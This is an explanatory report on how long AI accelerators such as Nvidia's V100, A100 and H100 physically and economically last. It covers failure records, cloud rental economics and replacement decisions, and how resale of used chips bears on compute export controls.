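# How long AI accelerators stay useful, and whether their resale weakens compute controls

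## What AI accelerators and compute controls are

AI accelerators are chips built for the arithmetic behind artificial-intelligence models. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia; Google designs its own kind, the tensor processing unit (TPU). Data centres buy accelerators by the thousand, run them for some years and then replace them, often while the old ones still work. Governments, especially that of the United States, restrict who may obtain the fastest ones because the largest AI models need so many of them. Used accelerators that still work therefore matter both to the people who finance data centres and to the people who write the restrictions.

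### Training, inference and what slows them down

A modern AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for multiplying them by the user's input. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time, while an accelerator has thousands of small arithmetic units working in parallel. Nvidia's V100 chip, from 2017, has 5,120 general-purpose units and 640 "tensor cores", which multiply small blocks of numbers in a single step (Nvidia, 2019).

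Training sets a model's parameters. The software feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word) with the real one, works out how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts them all slightly. Inference uses the finished model to compute an answer one token at a time, with the parameters fixed. A common rule of thumb is that inference takes two operations per parameter for each token and training takes six. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs 140 billion operations per token of output. Training the same model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A single A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020, would need some 640 years to do this at its full rated speed, so developers run thousands of accelerators at once to finish in weeks.

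An accelerator's performance depends on more than raw speed, because it can't multiply numbers that haven't reached it yet. The model must first fit in memory. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter model fills 140 gigabytes, which takes two of the larger, 80 GB version of the A100 or at least nine of the smaller, 16 GB version of the V100. The same memory also has to hold the KV cache, a working record of each conversation that grows in proportion to the length of the text (Chu, Patel and Nishball, *Vera Rubin*, 2026). At the chip-design conference Hot Chips 2026, Nvidia described typical inputs growing from between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to between 100,000 and 400,000 (ServeTheHome, *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026*, 2026). Training takes several times more memory per parameter than inference, since the accelerators must also store the pending correction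 to every parameter.

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which numbers travel from memory to the arithmetic units. To produce one token for one user, our two A100s must read all 140 GB of parameters, which takes about 34 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes about 0.2 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time. Operators avoid much of this idle time by serving many users at once, so that each reading of the parameters is shared among them, but every extra user needs another KV cache, and memory capacity becomes a limit again. When reading a user's prompt, the accelerator can process all the tokens together, so its raw arithmetic speed sets the limit. The two stages differ enough that Nvidia designed a separate accelerator, Rubin CPX, for the prompt stage, though Chu and colleagues report that Nvidia's plans for the chip have since changed.

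When a model spans several accelerators, the speed of the links between them also matters. In training, thousands of chips each process a share of the text and must pool their corrections before any can take the next step, so slow links leave fast chips idle. NVLink, Nvidia's direct chip-to-chip connection, carried 300 GB per second for each V100, and carries 600 for each A100, 900 for each H100 and 3,000 for each Rubin, the newest chip.

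Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s and ran it for a year. They list the handicaps of older GPUs in much the same terms: small memory, low memory bandwidth, slower arithmetic and slower links. They point out that an operator can make up for small memory or slow arithmetic by adding chips. The extra chips increase traffic over the links and raise the electricity bill.

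### Five generations of Nvidia chips

The table gives the high-end data-centre version of each chip. Speeds are in trillions of 16-bit operations per second (TFLOPS).

| Chip | Launched | 16-bit speed (TFLOPS) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Maximum power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 16 or 32 | 0.9 | 300 |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 40 or 80 | 1.6 or 2.0 | 400 |
| H100 | 2022 | 990 | 80 | 3.35 | 700 |
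| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 180 | 8 | 1,000 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | 288 | 19.2 | 2,300 |

Nvidia advertises 16-bit speeds of 1,979 TFLOPS for the H100 and 36,000 for a board of eight B200s, or 4,500 each. Both figures assume that half the numbers in a calculation are zeros that the chip can skip. Chu and colleagues report that programmers mostly ignored this feature because it reduced accuracy, so the table halves both figures. The launch years for the V100 and A100 follow Nvidia (2021); other sources sometimes date the V100 to 2018.

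In June 2026 Nvidia was still promising 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth for Rubin, but it now lists 19.2 TB/s. Rubin's 2,300 W figure is a maximum, and Chu and colleagues describe a second setting at 1,800 W that does more work per watt. None of the power figures include the rest of the machine. With that included, SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200* puts the B200's draw at roughly 1.7 kW per chip.

In nine years, 16-bit speed rose 32-fold while power rose less than eightfold. The gap between old and new chips is even wider than this suggests, because developers have been moving to 8-bit and even 4-bit number formats, which are less precise but need less memory and run faster. Nvidia has put most of its recent effort into these formats. Rubin performs 17,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, nearly four times as many as the B200, although its 16-bit speed is less than twice the B200's. The A100 predates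 the 8-bit format that developers now use for training, which Nvidia introduced with the H100.

Nvidia has also started shipping Rubin. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* reported the first shipments in August 2026. By the start of December, Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month, or about 72,000 chips, according to *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026).

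To add up stocks of different chips, researchers convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates how many chips smugglers have taken into China, converts them by peak speed on 8-bit operations, again without the speedup from skipping zeros. An A100 is a little under a third of an H100, so 400 of them count as 126 H100-equivalents. A Rubin chip counts as almost nine. The unit is convenient but crude, because it leaves out memory, links and power. It also counts 400 A100s in one well-connected data center the same as 400 scattered across a country.

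### What compute controls try to do

Compute controls are rules that limit who may obtain or use large amounts of AI computing power. Chips are attractive to regulate because they are physical objects and only a few companies design and make the advanced ones. The most important controls are American export rules, which are aimed mainly at China. In October 2022, as Epoch AI recounts, the US Commerce Department restricted exports of all advanced chips with certain characteristics, including speed, and a year later it tightened the rules. In April 2025 the department began to require a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had developed to comply with the earlier rules, but it relented in July. The rules govern where chips go much more than who computes on them. As of April 2026, customers in China could generally still rent accelerators in data centres abroad, subject to checks on the user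 and the use.

People who support compute controls want one of two rather different things from them, and old chips matter very differently in the two cases.

One aim of compute controls is to keep a rival behind the frontier. American export policy towards China mostly serves this aim. The relevant measure is the gap between the rival's computing power and that of the leading developers, who keep buying more chips. At the December shipping rate, Nvidia's Rubin chips alone add about 640,000 H100-equivalents a month, as much computing power as two million A100s. A few thousand A100s would still help a rival, but they would have closed much more of the gap in 2021.

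The other aim is to keep anyone without approval below a fixed amount of computing power. Its supporters think some AI systems would be dangerous in unapproved hands no matter how far ahead the leaders were. So far, such limits exist more in proposals than in law. Suppose a rule barred unlicensed groups from assembling more than 1,000 H100-equivalents. About 3,200 A100s would break it, and so would 114 Rubin chips, which fit in two racks. The A100s would still break it in 2030 if they still ran, because an accelerator counts the same toward a fixed cap as it ages. Progress at the frontier therefore doesn't make the cap easier to enforce.

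### Four meanings of "lifetime"

People who disagree about how long an accelerator lasts often mean different things by "lasts". The A100, now six years old, is a good example for separating these meanings.

An accelerator's *physical life* is the time until it fails and is not worth repairing. Many A100s still work. In March 2026, Cao and colleagues found used 40 GB A100s on eBay at about $1,900, compared with a launch price of $12,000, and buyers would be unlikely to pay $1,900 for broken ones.

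*Economic life* is the time for which a given owner earns more by running the accelerator than by switching it off or replacing it. Two identical A100s can therefore have different economic lives. Cloud companies still rent out A100s, so for those owners the chips' economic life has not ended. It may have ended years ago for an owner whose data centre has no electricity to spare, because each old chip uses power that a new one could use more productively. Nvidia advertises that its Rubin racks produce up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the previous generation. That is a manufacturer's best case, but a much smaller advantage would be enough to justify replacing an A100.

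*Book life* is the number of years over which a company spreads an accelerator's cost in its accounts. The company chooses it, within accounting rules. If two companies each bought an A100 for $12,000 in mid-2021 and charged an equal share of the cost each year, one using a five-year book life would have finished writing it off in mid-2026. One using six years would still have about $1,000 on its books now, even though the two chips may be in the same condition and doing the same work.

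The last meaning, *usefulness for a task*, is whether the accelerator can still do a stated AI job, whatever that costs compared with newer chips. One 80 GB A100 comfortably holds a model of 8 billion parameters, and two hold the 70-billion-parameter model from earlier. Frontier training is much harder for the A100. A developer who trains in 8-bit numbers on Rubin would have to use 16-bit numbers on A100s, and would need 56 of them to match one Rubin chip's peak speed. Those 56 draw about 22 kW, while the Rubin chip draws at most 2.3 kW. Large training runs use tens of thousands of chips, and at that scale the A100 is, for practical purposes, too slow, even though the chip itself has not changed since 2020.

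Much confusion comes from treating these as the same thing. In *Lifespan of AI Chips*, Kshirsagar argues that accelerators have a useful life of one to three years, while their owners spread the cost over five or six. He directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton and asks whether generous accounting helps the biggest companies shut out competitors. He bases the figure of one to three years on two separate claims. The first, about physical life, is an unnamed Google architect's estimate that heavily used GPUs survive one or two years, and three at most. The second, about economic life, is that newer chips are several times faster. Either could be right without the other, and the first would have to be checked against failure records, the second against rents and running costs. Kshirsagar puts less weight on wear than on the accounting.

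The distinctions matter for compute controls because an accelerator can reach the end of its economic life for one owner with years of physical life left. Cao and colleagues expect each round of replacement to send millions of used data-centre GPUs into the secondary market, the trade in used accelerators through brokers, refurbishers, marketplaces and auctions. The worry is that some will reach buyers whom compute controls are meant to exclude, who could then cheaply assemble large amounts of computing power that they are not allowed to buy new. This resale leak would add to diversion, the illegal redirection of controlled chips, usually new ones, to forbidden buyers.

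## How long the hardware keeps working

How long an accelerator physically lasts depends partly on who can repair it. A repair shop in China may be able to fix, at a profit, a fault that leads a large cloud company to replace the whole board. The fault is often outside the chip itself, since an accelerator is a board that also carries stacks of memory, power circuits and hundreds of small components.

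Most arguments about how long chips physically last go wrong by treating stopped jobs or logged errors as chip failures. A job can stop without any chip breaking, and a chip can keep working for years after logging thousands of errors.

### Interrupted jobs, recoverable errors and replaced chips

A memory error can interrupt a job without the chip needing replacement. In November 2024, an H100 in the University of Illinois's Delta supercomputer had a double-bit error, in which two bits in the same word of memory flip. Accelerators store check bits alongside their data, which let them correct one flipped bit but only detect two. The user's job crashed eleven seconds later. After a reset, the machine returned to service with the same chip about 19 hours later.

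*Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) describes how A100s and H100s recover from memory errors that they can't correct. The driver (the software that operates the chip) ends the program that was using the damaged address and blocks further use of that stretch of memory. At the next reset, the chip replaces the faulty row of memory with a spare, which it can do up to 512 times. On Delta, these mechanisms kept H100s usable after 92% of uncorrectable memory errors. Staff replace a chip when the swaps fail repeatedly or when it no longer starts.

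The amount of work a fault interrupts also depends on the job. The chips in a large training run work in step, so a single fault can halt all of them. If a chip serves a small model by itself, a fault stops only that chip's work.

### How 419 stoppages became a 9% failure rate

The most quoted failure data come from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unplanned stoppages in 54 days, about one every three hours. Meta attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs, including their NVLink connections, and 72 to the GPUs' memory. Even so, more than 90% of the run's time went to useful training.

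In October 2024 Tom's Hardware calculated a yearly failure rate from these numbers, which TrendForce's *Datacenter GPUs May Have an Astonishingly Short Lifespan* (2024) then repeated. Adding 148 and 72 gives 220 stoppages, which is 1.34% of 16,384 chips. Scaling that from 54 days to 365 gives about 9% a year, or 27% over three years. In December 2025 Duffy's CNN article *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* gave the same figure, citing a data scientist, David Bader, for the claim that about 9% of GPUs fail in a year.

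The arithmetic is correct, but 220 is the number of job interruptions, not the number of broken GPUs. Zeoli (2026) raises this objection in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* and adds that a reset clears most GPU memory errors. One bad machine can also stop a job many times. In a later Meta run on about 32,000 GPUs, described in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), engineers traced 37 interruptions to seven machines.

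The later run also gives reason not to treat the 54 days as typical. It had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, compared with about 3.8 for the Llama 3 run, which had eight GPUs to a server. Faults in the GPUs' arithmetic, previously the top cause, fell to fourth, at 7.4% of interruptions. Meta attributes the drop to its work on specific faults and to quickly isolating malfunctioning GPUs. Memory became the top cause, at 23%.

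Meta's figures don't show how many of the 220 stoppages led to a GPU being replaced. Some surely did, and a company that pulls suspect GPUs quickly may well replace more of them than a university does. The 9% is best read as a rough upper limit on the replacements those stoppages could have caused.

### What operators replaced

The Delta supercomputer's 448 A100s had 14,821 serious errors in 895 days, and staff replaced four chips, all because they no longer started up. That is a replacement rate of 0.36% a year over 1,098 chip-years. Its 608 H100s had 1,821 errors in 146 days, and staff replaced two, both for memory faults, which is a rate of 0.82% a year over 243 chip-years.

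These counts are so small that chance alone would allow a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 0.9% for the A100s and from 0.1% to 3% for the H100s. Conditions on Delta are also mild. Liquid cooling keeps the chips at about 40°C on average, and average utilization was 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s. The count also leaves out anything staff replaced while testing the machine before it opened, when errors were about ten times as frequent.

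That early burst is the first part of what engineers call the bathtub curve, in which failures are common in new hardware, rare for a long stretch, then common again as parts wear out. Cui and colleagues found no clear trend in Delta's errors after the machine opened, so they saw no sign of the final rise after two and a half years.

Their data give one reason to worry about newer chips. An H100 averaged about 10 years between uncorrectable memory errors, against 32 years for an A100, probably mainly because Delta's H100s have 96 GB of memory each and its A100s only 40 GB, yet both are limited to 512 row swaps. Eight swaps failed on the H100s in five months, while none failed on the A100s in the whole period. H100s may therefore run out of spare memory sooner, which fits with memory becoming the top cause of interruptions at Meta.

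Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee had a far larger fleet, the 27,756 V100s in its Summit supercomputer. In *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale*, Oles, Schmedding and colleagues (2024) examined Summit's logs from January 2020 to May 2022 and found double-bit errors on only 112 of the chips, or 0.4%. One chip accounted for about a tenth of the 295 errors. Thirty-three chips had more than one error, and Oak Ridge took 11 of those out of service. The monthly error count held steady throughout. Zeoli gives the period as five and a half years, which makes the chips look more than twice as reliable as the study found.

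Summit's figure covers only memory errors, so it would leave out a V100 that failed in another way. Oles and colleagues found that heavier long-term use of Summit's GPUs made later memory errors more likely, while high temperatures made no significant difference.

All of these chips were still with their first owner. The best record for used chips comes from the cluster of 128 second-hand V100s, where Cao and colleagues logged 58 hardware incidents in a year. Resets fixed 50 of them, and the other eight required replacing five processors, two network cards and one GPU. The paper's annual failure rate of 6.25% is those eight incidents divided by the 128 GPUs. The rate for GPUs alone is 0.8%, but because it is based on a single failure, the true figure could be as high as 4%. The team had stress-tested its cards and removed unsuitable ones beforehand, so a buyer who doesn't do this should expect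 more failures.

| Fleet | Chips | Period | Event counted | Events | Events per 100 chips a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 H100s | 54 days | Job stopped by a GPU or its memory | 220 | 9.1 |
| Delta | 448 A100s | 895 days | GPU replaced | 4 | 0.36 |
| Delta | 608 H100s | 146 days | GPU replaced | 2 | 0.82 |
| Summit | 27,756 V100s | 2.4 years | GPU with at least one double-bit error | 112 | 0.17 |
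| Second-hand cluster | 128 V100s | 1 year | GPU replaced | 1 | 0.78 |

If one chip in a hundred failed each year, 94% would still work after six years and 90% after ten. This assumes the failure rate stays constant as the chips age, but the records from Delta and Summit don't extend much past a fleet's early years.

### Titan

Titan, Summit's predecessor at Oak Ridge, is the reason to be careful with that assumption. It ran for nearly seven years with 18,688 Nvidia K20X GPUs. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020), an analysis of more than 100,000 chip-years, describes three rounds of repairs, two to the GPUs' mechanical assembly and one to their circuit boards. The last round followed a wave of failures that began in late 2015, when Titan started to lose several GPUs a day. The failures peaked in 2016 and ended in early 2017.

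Oak Ridge, Nvidia and Cray, which built Titan, traced the wave of GPU failures to a manufacturing defect. The boards carried a resistor that wasn't protected against sulphur, and silver sulphide slowly formed on it. Heat sped up the failures, and a GPU's chances of survival depended closely on how well it was cooled.

The figure of about 2.8 years to failure sometimes quoted for Titan's GPUs makes sense as the age at which boards with the bad resistor tended to fail, since the wave of failures began about three years into Titan's life. It can't be the average for the whole machine, because more than 100,000 chip-years at that rate would mean some 36,000 failures, nearly two for every GPU in Titan. The observed rate of several failures a day for a year and a half comes to only a few thousand.

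Titan is poor evidence that GPUs in general wear out in three years, because every board of one design had the same weak part and the parts aged together. But nothing in Titan's first years would have revealed the problem, and a similar flaw in any accelerator on sale now would be just as hard to detect early. The oldest H100s are only about four years old and the B200 is newer, so either could have such a flaw that hasn't appeared yet.

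### Where "one to three years" came from

Kshirsagar relies on an unnamed Google architect for the estimate that accelerators physically last one to three years. Zeoli traces the claim to a single post from 2024, which Tom's Hardware reported. TrendForce then summarised that report and repeated its warning that the estimate needed confirmation. The estimate assumes the 60% to 70% utilization usual in cloud data centres.

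The article that spread this estimate also calculated the 9% failure rate, but the two numbers are inconsistent. If 9% of chips failed each year, about three-quarters would still be working after three years. For none to last more than three years, at least a third of the original fleet would have to fail each year on average, which is far above even the inflated reading of Meta's data.

But in October 2025, according to Zeoli, Alphabet's head of infrastructure said that Google's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were running at full utilization. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors much the same about GPUs shipped six years earlier, as Duffy reports. Both companies gain if people believe that accelerators last, and their statements cover only the chips that survived, not how many didn't. Still, the statements rule out three years as a maximum lifespan.

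The French research centre that runs the Jean Zay supercomputer has less to sell because it keeps its GPUs in use for many years. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) reports that GPUs there do intensive computing for five or six years, busy 85% to 94% of the time, and then lighter work for several more. The centre spreads the manufacturing emissions of its 1,456 H100s, installed in 2024, over ten years, six of intensive use and four of light use. The ten years are a plan, since no H100 is anywhere near that old, but the first five or six match what the centre already does with its GPUs.

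The architect may have been thinking of how long a chip stays in the most demanding work. Experts whom Duffy interviewed estimated that chips spend between 18 months and three years training large language models, followed by several more years of lighter work. If so, the architect's figure is the time before owners move chips to other jobs, which tells us little about when the chips break. I would not treat it as a physical lifespan without supporting records, and existing records suggest a much longer one.

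### When the software moves on

A working chip can still lose its supplier's software support. Programs for Nvidia's GPUs run on CUDA, the company's software platform, and each new version supports only certain generations of chips. Version 13, released in August 2025, dropped Volta, the generation that includes the V100, which was then eight years old. Owners can keep running existing programs on CUDA 12, but they miss later improvements, and new AI software that needs version 13 won't run on their chips unless someone adapts it.

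Cloud companies set a second date when they stop renting out a type of chip. Zeoli lists several:

- The K80, an Nvidia GPU from 2014, left both Google's cloud and Microsoft's Azure after about seven years.
- Azure retired the V100 in September 2025.
- Google shut down its last P100s, the generation before the V100, on 21 September 2026.

In Zeoli's account, none of these chips was retired because it had stopped working. The retirement dates depend on how the cloud company prefers to use its space and power, so they show that many chips last at least that long but are weak evidence of how much longer the hardware could run.

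Losing support matters most to owners who depend on other people's software. Cao and colleagues wrote their own inference program for their V100s, mainly for speed, and a determined group with good programmers could do the same to keep unsupported chips useful. This gets harder each year as new models rely on features that the old chips lack. If Nvidia supports the A100 for eight years, as it did the V100, support will end in 2028, when most A100s will probably still work.

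## When an owner stops running an old accelerator

An accelerator's economic life ends when its owner decides to switch it off, and the right decision depends on whether the owner has spare electricity and space.

An owner with spare power and space should keep running a chip as long as its hourly revenue exceeds its hourly cash cost, which is the money the owner would save by switching it off. An owner with no spare power should keep an old chip only while it earns more per kilowatt, after running costs, than a new chip would earn after covering both its running costs and its purchase price. The old chip's original price doesn't matter in either case, because switching the chip off doesn't recover that money.

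### An A100 with power to spare

Amazon's cloud began renting out the A100 in 2020 at $4.10 an hour. Zeoli puts the going rate six years later at $1.02 to $1.58, and the cash cost of running one at about $0.40 an hour. Roughly $0.05 of that is electricity and $0.36 is colocation (rented data-centre space with cooling and a power connection). The chip therefore brings in two and a half to four times what it costs to run, so its owner should keep it on.

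The rents are market prices, but the costs are Zeoli's estimates and need checking. Nvidia's eight-chip A100 server draws up to 6.5 kW, or about 0.8 kW per chip, so the estimate of $0.05 an hour for power implies a low electricity price of around six cents per kilowatt-hour. Doubling that price would add only $0.05 an hour. Idle time matters more, because the owner has to rent out the chip for about 40% of the year to cover the $0.40 hourly cost at a rent of $1.02, or about a quarter of the year at $1.58.

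Colocation is the largest running cost, but a company that owns its building saves little of it by switching a chip off. If the space would otherwise stand empty, switching off an A100 saves the company only the electricity and some repairs, so it could sensibly keep the chip running at a rent far below $0.40.

Zeoli estimates that A100 rents have fallen by about 18% a year. If they kept falling at that rate from the middle of today's range, they would reach $0.40 an hour around 2032, when the oldest A100s will be twelve years old. Nvidia may well have stopped supporting the chip in new software by then. The owner could also sell, but Cao and colleagues found used A100s selling on eBay for $1,900, which is only about eight months of net earnings at the lowest rent if customers pay for 70% of the hours.

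### H100 rents from 2023 to 2026

In the summer of 2023 an H100 rented for more than $8 an hour. Zeoli reports that SemiAnalysis's composite index of H100 rents had dropped to $4.77 by mid-2024 and $3.60 by early 2025. One-year contracts hit a low of $1.70 in October 2025, then climbed to $2.35 by March 2026. The composite index stood at $2.75 on 14 September 2026. In October the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz used figures from Ornn Data to put H100 rents 35% above their January level, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. A100 rents had risen too.

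These numbers don't all measure the same thing. The composite blends prices from clouds and online marketplaces with surveys of contracts, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The one-year figure comes from a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers, who negotiate most rentals privately. List prices are higher still. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) reports that the neocloud Nebius raised its on-demand price for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October.

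So part of the apparent drop from $3.60 to $1.70 comes from a change in how the price was measured. On the composite alone, H100 rental prices had partly recovered from a very low point by September 2026, but they were still lower than in early 2025 and about a third of their 2023 peak.

Rising demand caused much of the shortage. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in one quarter, while open-weight models and video generators added to demand. Supply tightened at the same time. Contract prices for some kinds of memory were four or five times as high as a year earlier, server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen, and some operators delayed or dropped new clusters. AI labs renewed their leases on old H100s, which kept those chips off the market. By March, customers had booked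 all the capacity due to open before August or September. SemiAnalysis helps AI labs find GPUs to rent, so it sees many deals first-hand but is not a disinterested observer.

This surprised people because most of them had valued old chips by comparing them with new ones. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, explained that reasoning in a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. Every two years or so, Nvidia triples or quadruples performance while raising the price by 50% to 100%. By that reasoning, an H100 that rented for $2 in 2024 should rent for about $1 once Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200, is plentiful, and $0.70 once Rubin is.

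Patel thinks this would happen if buyers could get as many new chips as they wanted. They can't, so they will pay up to the amount an old chip can earn them, which has risen. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 needs less computation per token than GPT-4 did and gives much better answers, so the same H100 now produces more tokens and each is worth more.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who conducted the interview, extends the idea in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* (2026). He estimates that if an H100 could run the equivalent of a human software engineer, it should rent for over $250,000 a year at current wages. He accepts that millions of extra engineers would lower that value.

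### An H100 bought in 2023, year by year

Zeoli's example is an H100 bought in the second half of 2023 for $40,000, which includes its share of the cost of the server, network and storage. Customers pay for 70% of the hours in a year, or 6,132 hours, at the spot prices of the time. For years four to six, which have only just begun, he assumes a price of $2.35 an hour.

The running cost in his example is too low. He assumes an H100 costs $0.40 an hour to run, the same as an A100, although Nvidia's H100 server draws up to 10.2 kW, or about 1.3 kW per chip. If costs rise in proportion to power, the figure should be nearer $0.65. His totals also include running costs only for the hours when the chip is rented, but colocation fees are due around the clock. The last column corrects for both.

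| Year | Average rent implied ($/hour) | Net cash, Zeoli | Net cash at $0.65 for every hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.70 | $32,500 | $29,300 |
| 2 | 3.30 | $17,800 | $14,600 |
| 3 | 2.80 | $14,700 | $11,500 |
| 4, 5 and 6 (each) | 2.35 (assumed) | $12,000 | $8,700 |
| Six-year total | | $101,000 | $81,000 |

The correction cuts net cash by a fifth and the profit left after the $40,000 purchase price by a third. The chip now takes about 21 months to pay for itself, up from about 17. The correction doesn't change whether the chip should run now, because at $2.35 an hour the H100 still brings in more than three times its running cost. Even if customers keep paying for only 70% of the hours, it clears $8,700 a year.

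A more important assumption is that the owner always rented at spot prices. According to SemiAnalysis, most rentals by value are on longer contracts. Dylan Patel gives $2 an hour as a typical 2024 price. An owner who signed a five-year contract at that price, with the customer paying for every hour, would net $11,800 each year and need almost three and a half years to recover $40,000. The high early earnings in the table went to owners who could charge shortage prices in 2023 and 2024.

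Patel's own figure for the full cost of an H100, spread over five years, is $1.40 an hour. Spread over the same five years, $40,000 comes to $0.91 an hour. That leaves $0.49 for running costs and interest, so $0.65 may be somewhat high. He also reports that AI labs are signing new two- and three-year H100 contracts at up to $2.40 an hour. An owner who had budgeted for steadily falling rents is doing very well on such a contract.

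### When power runs short

In December 2025, when the market was near its bottom, Kshirsagar argued in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* that H100s had a poor future wherever electricity is scarce. Nvidia had claimed that older chips move to less demanding work and keep their value. He replied that a data centre with a fixed power supply can earn several times as much per kilowatt from new chips as from old ones, and that Nvidia widens this gap every 12 to 18 months. Once the gap is large enough, the owner loses money by keeping an old chip running, even if it works perfectly and has a customer. He cites the price-tracking firm Silicon Data for the claim that Blackwell chips are roughly 25 times as efficient, and concludes that once they are plentiful, H100s at such sites will be "untenable at any rental price".

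He also argues that rents had already collapsed to operating cost plus a small margin. This is wrong, because the rents he gives, $2.10 for an H100 and $1.35 for an A100, are each more than three times the running costs estimated above. His point about power could still be right, because a chip can comfortably cover its running costs while using a kilowatt that would earn more powering something else.

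The replacement test can be written as a comparison. Let r be the old chip's hourly rent, c its hourly running cost and k the kilowatts it uses, with R, C and K for the new chip. P is the new chip's purchase price, including interest, spread over each hour of its life. The owner should keep the old chip while

(r − c) / k > (R − C − P) / K

P applies only to the new chip, because the owner has already paid for the old one. Power, cooling and space cost about the same per kilowatt for either chip, so they nearly cancel out. The old chip is therefore still worth keeping if it brings in up to P / K less rent per kilowatt than the new one.

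This calculation uses the September H100 rent of $2.75, the midpoint of the A100 rent range, and a running cost of $0.50 an hour per kilowatt, which Zeoli's A100 estimate implies. The new chip is a GB200 or GB300, a Blackwell chip that Nvidia sells in racks of 72. SemiAnalysis treats 50 megawatts as enough for about 24,000 GB300s, or about 2.1 kW each.

The new chip's rent and cost are rougher estimates. Google is reportedly paying SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 GB200s and GB300s, or about $11.20 an hour each. Dwarkesh Patel described that in July as roughly double the spot price, so the table uses $5.60. SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* finds that a GB200 has to be at least 1.6 times as fast as an H100 to do the same work at a lower total cost. Multiplying Dylan Patel's $1.40 by 1.6 gives $2.24 an hour to buy and run the new chip.

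| Chip | Rent per hour | Power (kW) | Rent per kW | Cost per kW | Left over per kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, already owned | $1.30 | 0.8 | $1.63 | $0.50 | $1.13 |
| H100, already owned | $2.75 | 1.3 | $2.12 | $0.50 | $1.62 |
| GB200 or GB300, bought new | $5.60 | 2.1 | $2.67 | $1.07 | $1.60 |

The H100 and the new chip leave about the same amount per kilowatt after costs, and the A100 leaves less. The inputs are rough and come from different months, so the tie is uncertain. If the new chip costs 30% more to buy, which is plausible after the rise in server prices, the H100 is clearly better. At Nebius's October list prices, the new chip is better. A B200 rented at $8.50 an hour and drawing 1.7 kW leaves about $3.70 per kilowatt if its total cost is also $2.24 an hour, compared with just under $3.00 for an H100 at $4.50. But the B200's rent has to hold up for years for the owner to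 recover the purchase price, while an owner who keeps running an H100 puts no new money at risk.

Neither version comes near the result that a 25-fold advantage would suggest. If customers got 25 times as much out of every watt and paid in proportion, a B200 would rent for more than 30 times as much as an H100, but Nebius charges only 1.9 times as much. At peak, a B200 does only about 1.6 times as many 8-bit operations per watt as an H100, which explains part of the difference. Much larger gains come from running big models in 4-bit precision on fast-linked racks, but many customers do other work. SemiAnalysis notes that for some training jobs the H100 still gives the best performance for the money.

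SemiAnalysis' *AI Value Capture* gives an even larger figure, with Blackwell producing up to 30 times as many tokens per second as Hopper (the H100's generation). That figure compares Blackwell now with Hopper a year ago, so it includes a year of software improvements. The same article reports that H100 contract prices have risen 40% from their low.

The rise in H100 rents makes Kshirsagar's argument look weaker than it is. The test depends on the old chip's rent relative to the new one's, and by Andreessen Horowitz's figures, B200 rents rose 120% between January and October 2026 while H100 rents rose 35%. An owner whose data centre was full therefore had more reason in October than in January to replace H100s with newly delivered B200s. "At any rental price" goes too far, but Kshirsagar is right about the direction.

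### What owners did in 2026

Most owners kept their old chips. In August 2026 the neocloud CoreWeave told investors that it had signed an A100 contract running into 2029, when the design will be nine years old. On CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), its managers also said that earlier generations were largely sold out and that the company had raised prices by about 25% across its products in July. CoreWeave didn't disclose the contract's price or size, and its finance chief said that only a very limited part of the fleet was due for renewal. The contract shows that at least one customer expects to want A100s in 2029, but it is unknown how many others would sign one.

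Amazon's cloud chief claimed in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server, according to *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* by Goedecke, a software engineer. Goedecke concedes that Amazon might have had spares to swap in.

In October, a provider in China was asking 84,000 yuan a month for each of 128 H100 servers on a five-year lease, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*. That is 14.58 yuan (roughly $2) per chip per hour, only slightly less than the asking price for a one-year lease. Nobody had signed yet. Chinese customers also can't freely buy newer chips, which makes old ones worth more to them.

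The most widely quoted claim is Mark Zuckerberg's, that Meta would probably keep using its GPUs for a while after writing them off, because even an H100 was worth more than it had been a year before. He made it on 12 October 2026 while explaining why Meta owns its data centres, in an interview with John Collison for the podcast Cheeky Pint, *Muse Wonder* (2026). Feeley's essay on the interview quotes the passage and gives Zuckerberg's reason, that "compute continues being constrained".

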